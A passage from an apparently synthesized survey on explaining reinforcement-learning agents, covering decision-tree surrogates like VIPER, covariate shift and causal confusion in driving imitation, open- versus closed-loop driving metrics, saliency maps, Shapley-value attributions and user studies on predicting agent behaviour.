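| Reward (the agent earns 33) | 0 | 32.5 |

"Always left" misses the only turn that matters, so it earns no reward. "Always right" disagrees with the agent at every step of the agent's route but earns almost as much as the agent does. In a longer row, the share of wrong actions for "always left" shrinks towards zero, but its reward stays at zero. Bastani and colleagues therefore weight each wrong action by the reward it loses, and "always right" does better on that measure.

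Neither policy describes the agent well. "Always left" matches the agent's direction but leads to a different outcome, and "always right" gets nearly the same reward as the agent by a route the agent never takes.

VIPER's weights are also cruder than the measure that separates the two policies, because they depend on the worst available action rather than the action the tree takes. In the example, every cell on the agent's route has some action that ends the run with nothing, so by the paper's definitions the cell with the turning gets the same weight, 33, as every other cell on the route.

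The weighting made trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of the screen image. A tree with 769 nodes won every point, as the original network did. DAgger, which doesn't use the weights, needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. To win by an average of 20 points instead of the maximum 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. For a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, against the network's 4,189. A tree can therefore perform at or near the agent's level, but few people could read a tree of that size as an explanation.

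A tree and a network can also both play perfectly in tests and still differ from some starting positions. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, the network scored the maximum over 50 test games, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. Fifty perfect games rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 6%. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that searches all permitted starting positions for a losing game, and it found one for the tree. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss. The original network did not lose from that position, so using the tree to predict the network's game would have given the wrong result.

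They repaired the tree by adding one node, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network, which may have losing positions of its own. This matters a great deal to someone who keeps the network in control and uses the tree to explain it, but not to someone who puts the tree in control.

### Trees small enough to read

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) tested VIPER on 13 small tasks, limiting trees to three levels of questions and therefore at most eight leaves. Scores were scaled so that random choices score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. VIPER's trees scored at least 0.98 on four tasks. On a 12-by-12 grid representing a frozen lake with holes, they scored 0.19, although a tree of the same size could score 0.68.

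The map of the runs shows that VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the expert's choices on the right-hand side of the lake, where the expert often went but the tree never did. This left the tree with too few leaves to avoid the holes on its own route. It is a visible example of misspecification, because the training method does not identify which of the expert's choices a small tree can safely leave out.

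Vos and Verwer's alternative searches directly for the small tree with the highest reward. Given two hours per task, it matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks. But the search does not use the agent's choices, so the resulting tree explains how to do the task, not how a particular agent does it. On a three-dimensional navigation task, an exact copy of the best policy took 68 decision nodes, while the direct search found a seven-node tree that performed equally well. The two trees probably make different choices in some states.

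When several agents act together, the states one tree encounters also depend on what controls the other agents. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams, using trees at most six levels deep. One version trained each tree alongside teammates still controlled by neural networks. Another trained all the trees together, and the resulting teams coordinated better. Both versions generally outperformed trees fitted only to the networks' recorded episodes. A surrogate tested among the original teammates may therefore behave differently once surrogates replace the whole team.

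### When both scores are high

Several recent studies have copied agents into simpler models and reported both the copy's agreement with the agent and its return, the total reward from a run. A copy can score high on both and still behave differently from the agent over a run. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a cart into a decision tree. The tree's forces closely followed the network's on recorded states, and the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in all 50 runs. But the network pushed the cart smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions. The tree's runs correctly predict whether the pole falls, but they would give a badly wrong estimate of wear on the motor.

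A copy can even outperform the original. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) used a decision tree in a user study on the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, partly because the tree outperformed the agent it copied. A copy that reliably scores higher than the original must sometimes choose different actions, and those differences affect the outcome. Participants had to work out the tree's action, so they could get every answer right and still be wrong about what the agent would do.

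High fidelity can also mean little if the recorded runs have little variety. *ReShap* (2026) compares the fidelity and return of three kinds of surrogate for agents trained with three learning algorithms. It omits one fidelity score in each of two Atari games because the recorded runs contained fewer than two distinct actions. On such runs, a rule that always chose the one recorded action would have a fidelity of 100%, even if the agent would act differently in a situation that the recording missed.

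Testing on held-out data does not solve this. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and measures fidelity on another 20,000 pairs. The second set guards against a tree that has memorised its examples, but it does not guard against covariate shift unless the tree controlled some of the episodes that produced that set. These trees are also large, with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15.

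### Steering error and driving

Testing every driving model on the road is expensive and dangerous, so developers have a practical reason to study how models score on recorded drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to imitate an automated expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. The models differed in amount of training data, cameras, network depth and training method. Each received a camera image and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection" and produced a steering angle, while the expert controlled the throttle and brake. The researchers compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with the share of 25 trips it completed in a town and weather absent from its training.

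Among the half of the models with the lowest recorded error, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value. If the relation is linear, steering error accounts for about 15% of the variation in success. Leaving out the worst models probably reduced the correlation, but a developer choosing among good models would be comparing models within this range.

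Codevilla and colleagues found that two models had the same squared error in the unfamiliar town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. They also examined two other models with similar recorded errors. One crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips. A large, brief error during a turn can cause a crash but barely change an average over hours of driving.

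Other ways of scoring the same recordings did better:

| Score on recorded drives | Correlation with success (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Share of steps with an error large relative to the correct angle | 0.64 |
| Share of steps with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

Weighting errors by speed, or adding them up over successive steps, did not improve on the absolute error, which surprised Codevilla and colleagues. They also tried using the scores to pick the best-driving model from small groups. They picked correctly in 6 of 12 cases with squared error and in 10 with the relative-error score.

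A score on recorded steps can also rank two models in the wrong order. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained one model only to imitate about 60 days of human driving. For a second model, they added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In some of its training examples, only those penalties counted. On 10,000 recorded examples, the first model predicted the human's path more accurately. But in 20 simulations that started the car off-centre on a curved road, the first model never recovered and the second always did. With a parked car in the way, the first model collided in about half the tests and the second in 10%. Both models could follow a lane and stop at a red light, so testing only simple tasks like these would not have revealed the difference.

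### Copies that use the wrong cue

Some copies fail because they rely on an input that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving models. One model's input shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other's shows only the road. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, nobody presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car does not stop for a pedestrian.

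To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input of several simulated tasks. In Pong, they printed it as a number in the corner of the screen. A copy trained on these screens matched held-out recordings more closely than one trained on ordinary screens. But it scored lower when it played, although a copy with more information is usually expected to do at least as well.

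They found the same pattern in results from an earlier study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both models received an overhead view of the scene, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| | With the car's history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

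The collision counts varied widely, by ±5.7 and ±2.6, but all three driving measures favour the model with the higher recorded error.

A useless rule can easily reach high fidelity. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 steps and stops at three red lights. It changes between moving and standing still six times, so the rule "do the same as in the last step" matches it in about 99.4% of steps. But a surrogate that drives by this rule and starts out moving never stops. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a common form of causal confusion. Bansal and colleagues likewise warn that a network that sees its own past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, so they hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

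Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem or just covariate shift. The two descriptions seem compatible, because the link between the brake light and braking holds in the recordings but fails in the states the copy creates. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a special remedy for one case works in another, and the general remedy, querying the expert during new runs as DAgger does, takes a lot of resources. The paper also describes a shortcut that solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data will remove it.

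People who explain trained agents have an advantage here, because they can query the agent. De Haan and colleagues note that switching the brake light on or off and watching whether the expert's braking changes would show that the light doesn't cause the braking. Their method trains a network that can work with any subset of the inputs. It then finds a good subset either by asking the expert about states where different subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network act with different subsets and comparing the rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, decide which inputs the copy should ignore by varying the state in which a run begins, without querying the expert.

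### Newer driving models

The older studies used small networks, and newer benchmarks score a plan by more than its distance from a human's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published scores for recent models to see whether open-loop scores now predict closed-loop driving better. They took the closed-loop scores from Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA and combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. They compared rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated.

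Wang and colleagues report a correlation of ρ = −0.36 (p = 0.43) across seven models between driving performance and the distance from the planned path to the human path. A strongly negative value would mean that models whose planned paths are closer to the human path drive better. Recalculating from the scores in the paper gives ρ = −0.14. Neither value is significant, but seven models are too few to rule out a relation. With ρ = −0.14, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7.

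They also examined NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded scenes on collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, comfort and progress. Across eight models, NAVSIM scores correlated with Bench2Drive scores at ρ = 0.90 (p = 0.002). The sample is again very small, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The models also differ in their sensors, networks and training data. Repeated Bench2Drive tests of a single model can differ by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between some models ranked next to each other.

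Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and avoiding collisions only 0.45. The model SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe margin, but came fifth of the eight in closed loop. Wang and colleagues suggest cautious driving as a possible explanation, though their correlations do not establish it. In NAVSIM, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does, and driving a little slowly for four seconds lowers the score only slightly. On a full route, a slow car can miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

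*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap on turns. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, four leading models produced successful plans in 86–95% of cases. When the same models drove 269 turns across three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop rule for passing was less strict. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%. About nine in ten failures happened without a collision with another vehicle, most often because the car left the road.

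Gao and colleagues measured the covariate shift directly for one model. Inside junctions, the model's plan two seconds ahead was more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when the model started from positions recorded from human drivers, and in 12% when it started from positions it had reached by itself.

Small differences decided the outcome of many turns. In one simulator, most models had 23–41% of turns that they passed from some starting positions and failed from others, and the passing and failing drives looked alike until the car entered the junction. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had passed, but only when the car was rotated in one direction, which depended on the model. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 tests. Gao and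 colleagues also tried correcting each plan for the car's heading error on turns that had failed. The models then passed about half of these turns, but almost none when the correction was the same size with a random sign. These tests support the view that uncorrected heading errors cause many of the failures.

Closed-loop scores also have problems. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes replaces a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, removing this help reduced the score of one model, UniAD, from 53.42 to 19.76 but hardly changed that of another, VAD. A baseline that ignored every sensor, drove at a constant speed and steered towards the route points scored 48.57. Much of UniAD's score therefore came from the controller's steering. UniAD already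 ranks last among the eight models in Wang and colleagues' stronger result, so lowering its score would not change the correlation, but correcting the other models' scores could.

A closed-loop result may not carry over to another simulator either. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the same model passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Likewise, a surrogate that forecasts an agent well in simulation may not forecast it well in a real building or street.

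### Agents that use websites and phones

Recorded tasks for agents that operate websites or phones raise a further difficulty, because more than one next step is often correct. Suppose the person in a recording books a train by entering the destination before the date. An agent that enters the date first disagrees with the recording but may book the same train. Another agent may agree with every step except the last and book the wrong train.

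Agents with the same step accuracy can therefore complete very different shares of their tasks. If an agent matches the recording in 95% of steps, mismatches occur independently, and each one makes the task fail, it completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of 20-step tasks. If half of the mismatches are equally good alternatives, it completes about 60%. If it can also notice its errors and go back, it may complete nearly all the tasks. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to let the agent continue from its own steps and check the final state of the booking.

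### When recorded scores do predict behaviour

Scores on recorded steps predict success better when the test includes states away from the expert's usual path. Codevilla and colleagues raised the correlation between squared steering error and success from 0.39 to 0.54 by using recordings in which they had disturbed the expert's steering. It rose to 0.77 when they added views from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble the model's input when the car points the wrong way. In ChauffeurNet, artificially disturbed test examples also revealed the plain model's weakness, as its error on them was larger than that of a version trained on such disturbances. Someone building a surrogate can collect such data by disturbing the agent in a simulator or by using DAgger.

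Artificial disturbances are only a partial substitute for the copy's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues gave their driving model extra training in recovering from deviations at a turn. It then recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate deviations, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new data. But it did no better than that model on turns it drove without interference, in any of the three simulators. Training on states the model had reached by itself was more useful. When those examples were left out, the share of turns passed fell by 9 to 15 percentage points.

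Error on recordings also predicts driving failures better when the models differ only in size or amount of training. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report on Waymo's driving models, used one simple design and varied the amount of training computation. As computation increased, error on recordings and the number of failures in 30-second simulated drives fell along similar curves. The report suggests that earlier studies found a weaker relation partly because they compared models with different designs and training goals.

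This is good evidence for comparisons within a family, with some reservations. The tests counted collisions as failures, but also making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the closed-loop score rewards imitation. The researchers also used closed-loop runs to adjust every model to a similar level of assertiveness, which removed one source of disagreement. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise found that closed-loop driving improved steadily with more training data, whether models learned by imitation or by trial and error. By contrast, *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) compared different models that predict other road users' movements, and found that greater accuracy on recordings did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, versions with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well or better.

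*ORCAID* (2026) provides similar evidence for surrogates. It fits short rules to agents with continuous actions and scores each surrogate by its reward relative to the agent's and by its error in reproducing the agent's actions. Cubist, an older rule-learning method, came closest to ORCAID on both measures, and the remaining surrogates usually had larger errors. Someone who fits trees of several sizes to one agent by one method can therefore reasonably expect trees with higher fidelity to give better forecasts. The same difference in fidelity is weaker evidence for choosing between a tree and a linear formula, or between a surrogate that uses the agent's last action and one that does not.

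## What do feature attributions reveal about an agent's later actions?

A feature attribution is a set of scores, so a forecaster can't run it in a simulator as they could a surrogate. To predict the agent's later actions, they must first turn the scores into a claim about behaviour, such as "this agent aims for gaps in the wall", and the forecast's accuracy depends on that claim.

### How a saliency map is computed

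The method of Greydanus and colleagues starts with the current screen image I and a blurred copy of it, A. For each position (i, j), a mask M is close to 1 at that position and fades to 0 around it. The altered image combines the two, pixel by pixel:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The saliency of the position at time t is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²,

where z is the list of raw scores the network gives the actions before it converts them into probabilities. The agents had a memory of earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current one. Greydanus and colleagues computed S at every fifth pixel in each direction and laid the results over the screen in blue. A second map, in red, uses the network's estimate of future reward instead of z.

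Suppose blurring a patch changes the scores of an agent's three actions by 0.6, −0.8 and 0. Then S is ½ × (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5. Changes of −0.6, 0.8 and 0 also give 0.5, so the map does not show which action's score the patch raised. If blurring raises all three scores by 1, S is 1.5, even though the action probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores, stay the same.

Readers usually take a bright patch on a saliency map as a sign of a strategy spanning many later actions, though each map covers only one frame. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a brick wall, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through it so that the ball can bounce along the top. In one game, the maps highlighted the far left of the wall for 70 frames, which Greydanus and colleagues interpreted as a "tunneling mode". They also concluded from maps of Space Invaders that the agent picks out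 a target, tracks it and shoots.

### Changing the game to test the map

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct evidence. For one, the evidence was maps from further runs, and for the other two it came from changing what the agent saw. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

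Atrey and colleagues recommended stating each claim in a form that an experiment can refute: objects X are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise Y, which leads it to behave in way Z. They tested three such claims by changing the game with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter move a brick or an enemy and then draws the new screen correctly. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces a screen that the game would never show.

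They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made three types of map. A Jacobian map shows how fast the action scores change as each pixel changes. A perturbation map uses the blurring method above. An object map covers one recognised object at a time with the background colour and measures how the estimated action values change.

If the Breakout agent had learned to identify a tunnel and aim for it, as claimed, the tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, also changed the saliency pattern. The saliency therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

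In Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to appear at the same point. During play, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected in the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern as in normal play. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one correlation was statistically significant.

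This is the most useful of the three results for a forecaster. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but runs with nearly identical maps went very differently.

The third claim was that the agent detects nearby enemies and avoids them, because enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies became more salient as it approached (r = −0.28). But when Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy closer or further away themselves, the correlation was only −0.03, and none of the other enemies showed an effect. The different types of map gave similar results.

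Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. Their Breakout and enemy tests measured saliency, not the agents' actions, so although the inference from the maps failed, the agents may still aim at tunnels or dodge enemies. The earlier interpretation of the Pong maps, that the agent had overfitted to its opponent, is the same kind of hypothesis, and a game against a different opponent would test it.

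Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods for producing saliency maps on four Atari games. They tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned and whether the maps identify the inputs the network relies on. Both tests concern single decisions, so a map could pass them and still be a poor guide to the agent's behavior over a whole run.

### The action, the estimate and the result

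The Amidar experiment compared a feature's influence on the network's output with its influence on the reward. Shapley values, which SHAP computes by averaging over the orders in which features become known, can measure either influence. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that for an agent, a feature's Shapley value depends on which quantity is being divided among the features.

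Feature attributions can explain the probability of an action, the network's estimate of future reward, or the agent's performance. When only some features are known, Beechey and colleagues average the action's probability over all the states that share those feature values, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. They average the estimate of future reward in the same way. Performance is the reward the agent earns when it acts without the hidden features, using the averaged action probabilities. Beechey and colleagues hide the features either in one state or throughout the run.

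Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor with two cells, a start and a fork. Ward A is to the left of the fork and ward B is to the right. The robot observes two features, its cell and the label on its parcel, and half the parcels go to each ward. It moves forward from the start, then turns left for A or right for B. Bumping into a wall carries no penalty and leaves the robot where it was. Reaching the correct ward gives a reward of 1, reaching the wrong one gives 0, and either ends the run.

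The robot is at the start with a parcel for ward A, and it moves forward. If neither feature is known, the probability that it moves forward is 0.5, because it does so in half of the states it visits. Knowing only the label leaves this at 0.5, while knowing the cell raises it to 1, whether or not the label is known. The cell's Shapley value is therefore 0.5 and the label's is 0.

Features can also be hidden throughout the run. Without the label, the robot still reaches the fork but then turns left or right with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5. If it sees the label but not the cell, it moves forward or left with equal probability in both cells. It bumps into some walls but eventually reaches ward A and earns 1. The label therefore adds 0.5 to the expected reward whichever feature is revealed first, and the cell adds nothing.

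| Quantity explained at the start | Cell | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving forward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Estimate of future reward (always 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, with features hidden only in this state | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, with features hidden throughout the run | 0 | 0.5 |

All four rows are correct. If a nurse swaps the label, the robot's next action stays the same but the parcel goes to the other ward. Someone who sees only the first row could easily conclude, wrongly, that the label is irrelevant.

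Beechey and colleagues give a similar example from noughts and crosses. The agent must block its opponent's winning move, but against a perfect opponent every game ends in a draw if the agent plays well. The estimated reward is the same for every board, so no square gets credit for it. In the performance values, the opponent's two marks get the most credit, since they show the agent where to block. A feature can also get credit for an action but none for performance, as when a road sign makes a car turn left at a junction where both routes are equally short.

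According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically compute SHAP values for every state in an episode or a set of episodes. Averaging these values over a run does not give a fuller picture. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) prove that a feature's average contribution to the probability of an action is always zero over the states the agent visits, because each score measures a departure from the agent's own average and the departures cancel. In the corridor, the cell's value for "forward" is 0.5 at the start and −0.5 at the fork. Averaging the absolute values of the scores avoids this but discards their direction.

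Performance values can also mislead. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained why a simulated taxi's east–west position contributed less to its performance than its north–south position. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They had found a plausible reason for the wrong numbers by considering only some of the feature combinations that go into a Shapley value. They advise readers to test any explanation based on such values.

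Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to predict the values instead. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states, the predictions had a mean squared error below 0.01. They also trained networks on versions with billions of states, but had no exact values to compare those predictions with.

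Their experiments also show that an attribution depends closely on the policy it describes. During training, the error in an agent's attributions jumped whenever its policy changed quickly. The error stayed fairly low only when they updated the explaining network at least ten times for each update of the agent. Data from earlier versions of the agent gave less accurate results than data from the current one, even after a statistical correction. A developer who retrains an agent should therefore recompute its attributions before using them in a forecast.

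### When attributions are no better than guessing

The attributions discussed so far were correct, but they didn't address the agent's later actions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attributions can also fail to show how the output would change if one feature of the current input changed, even though they seem made for that purpose.

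Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients averages the model's rate of change along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorem also requires features that vary over a range, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the current input, and a rich class of possible models. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough because they can represent piecewise linear functions.

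Suppose a network's probability of turning left depends only on the brightness of a doorway. The probability is 0.6 at both the current brightness of 5 and the baseline of 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between these probabilities, 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. At a brightness of 6, the probability could be 0.9 in one such network and 0.3 in another. The attribution is zero for both, so it cannot show whether a brighter doorway makes a left turn more or less likely, or whether brightness matters at all.

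Bilodeau and colleagues show that a rich class always contains such pairs. Take any yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the current input, and any rule for answering it from the attribution. Let the sensitivity be the rule's chance of being right on the worst model for which the answer is yes, and the specificity its chance on the worst model for which the answer is no. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

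which a coin toss also achieves, with 0.5 + 0.5.

This is a worst-case result, so they also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

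The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, the attributions give the right answer, and for a small enough change, the gradient, which is the model's rate of change at the input, is reliable. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs. In an example with ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That is practical for many trained agents, since each evaluation is a single pass through a network.

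The theorem does not strictly cover Beechey and colleagues' action values when features are correlated, because those values can credit a feature that the policy ignores, which breaks the linearity condition. However, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. Averaging over many models gives correlated features equal credit, but it no longer ranks them against each other. The average also describes a group of agents, which is a drawback for someone explaining one particular agent.

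The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues matters for sequences because predicting how a run would go with a brighter doorway usually requires knowing how the next action would change, and a SHAP value may not help even with that. But the theorem concerns one output near one input. It does not include a time horizon or imply that errors grow with the length of the run, and it does not rule out good forecasts in states where someone has observed the agent directly. Even an attribution method that escaped the theorem would not be enough to forecast a run, because the forecast also requires knowing the environment's dynamics.

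### Attributions backed by tests

The best defence of attributions is that they help in choosing which tests to run. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system on this principle and tested it on Crafter, a game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. An LLM uses SHAP and other tools to draft answers to questions about an agent. The system splits each draft into claims and checks the doubtful ones by editing the game state and running the agent's policy on the result. If the draft attributes an action to nearby iron, for example, the system can remove the iron and see whether the action changes. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

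To score an explanation, another LLM uses it to make five predictions about what the agent would do after particular edits to the state. The researchers then run the agent's policy on the edited states.

| Method | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Standard dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 |
| LLM with tools, without checks | 0.17 |
| LLM with tools, asked to reconsider its draft | 0.18 |
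| LLM with tools and checks against the agent | 0.46 |

The gain came from checking against the agent, since asking the LLM to reconsider its draft made almost no difference. But more than half of the predictions were still wrong. The predictions also differ between methods, because each method's predictions come from its own explanations. The experiment doesn't show how much SHAP contributed, since the system might have done as well with state edits alone.

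*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP outside reinforcement learning, so it gives only a rough idea of what SHAP can contribute here. It altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the features' SHAP values. The values correlated weakly with the size of a feature's effect (about 0.26 to 0.28) and showed no significant relation to its direction. On this evidence, SHAP is somewhat useful for choosing which features to test, but a poor guide to what will happen when they change.

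Attributions can also be more informative when they explain outcomes, as the parcel label shows. But outcome attributions reduce a run to a single number, so they cannot distinguish two routes that earn the same reward. Chaduvula and colleagues found that attributions for LLM agents could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably locate what went wrong in a particular run.

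Kim and colleagues included questions about an agent's future plans, and 48% of the predictions drawn from those answers were correct. But these predictions, too, were scored on the agent's next action after an edit. To test a claim about a whole run, the experimenter has to make the edit and let the agent continue to the end. Atrey and colleagues ran the agent for 1,000 steps after changing the score in Amidar, and found differences in reward that the maps had not shown. In the corridor, the robot would turn towards the other ward only on the second step after the label was swapped, so a one-step test would seem to confirm that the label is irrelevant.

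## Do people who see explanations predict the agent better?

Testing people only on an agent's next move can mislead in the same way as one-step tests of attributions, because someone may predict that move correctly without knowing where the agent is heading. Whether explanations seem to help therefore depends heavily on what researchers asked people to predict.

### What the studies measure

Researchers most commonly test people by asking them to predict the agent's next action. In other tests, people judge which of two agents plays better, what goal an agent is pursuing, or what it will do in a situation where they have never seen it. In many studies, people also say how well they think they understand the agent.

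A person can predict an agent's next action by knowing only what its policy does in one state. Choosing the better of two agents means comparing the results of whole runs, but a person can choose correctly without knowing what either agent will do. Of these three tasks, predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar state is the closest to forecasting a run.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them, and use self-ratings as a complement. (In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.) Ratings and trust are still common measures. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) explained a self-driving car's choices by simulating alternatives to what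 happened. Participants rated these explanations at least as highly as ones written by other people, and the explanations increased their trust in self-driving cars. Neither result shows whether participants could predict what the car would do.

### Predicting the next action

An explanation of one decision can help people predict the next one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims. They fitted a decision tree to the agents with DAgger, took the path through the tree that led to the current action, and had an LLM describe that path in plain words. Twenty-nine participants watched part of a run, predicted the next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high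 with these explanations as with none. At that ratio, someone who is right half the time without an explanation would be right about 80% of the time with one.

Two other kinds of explanation in the study did much worse. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with explanations the LLM wrote from a sample of the agent's recorded actions, and 18 times as high as with a literal transcription of the tree's path. These ratios suggest that people predicted worse with either of the weaker explanations than with none, although Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of that difference.

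People's preferences among explanations did not match how accurately they predicted the agent. They showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those based on recorded actions. They preferred explanations written by a human expert to the tree-based ones, though they predicted about equally well with both. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but they accepted it because it could have fitted some other agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

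In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked 81 people to predict the route of an agent that crosses a room to a green square while avoiding certain coloured shapes. Participants did not know which shapes were dangerous, and the researchers set up the first round so that everyone guessed wrong. Each group then received a different explanation and predicted the route in two more rounds.

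| What people saw after each round | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's choice only | 11 of 20 |
| A heat map of expected reward across the room | 12 of 19 |
| The average expected reward of each route | 14 of 21 |
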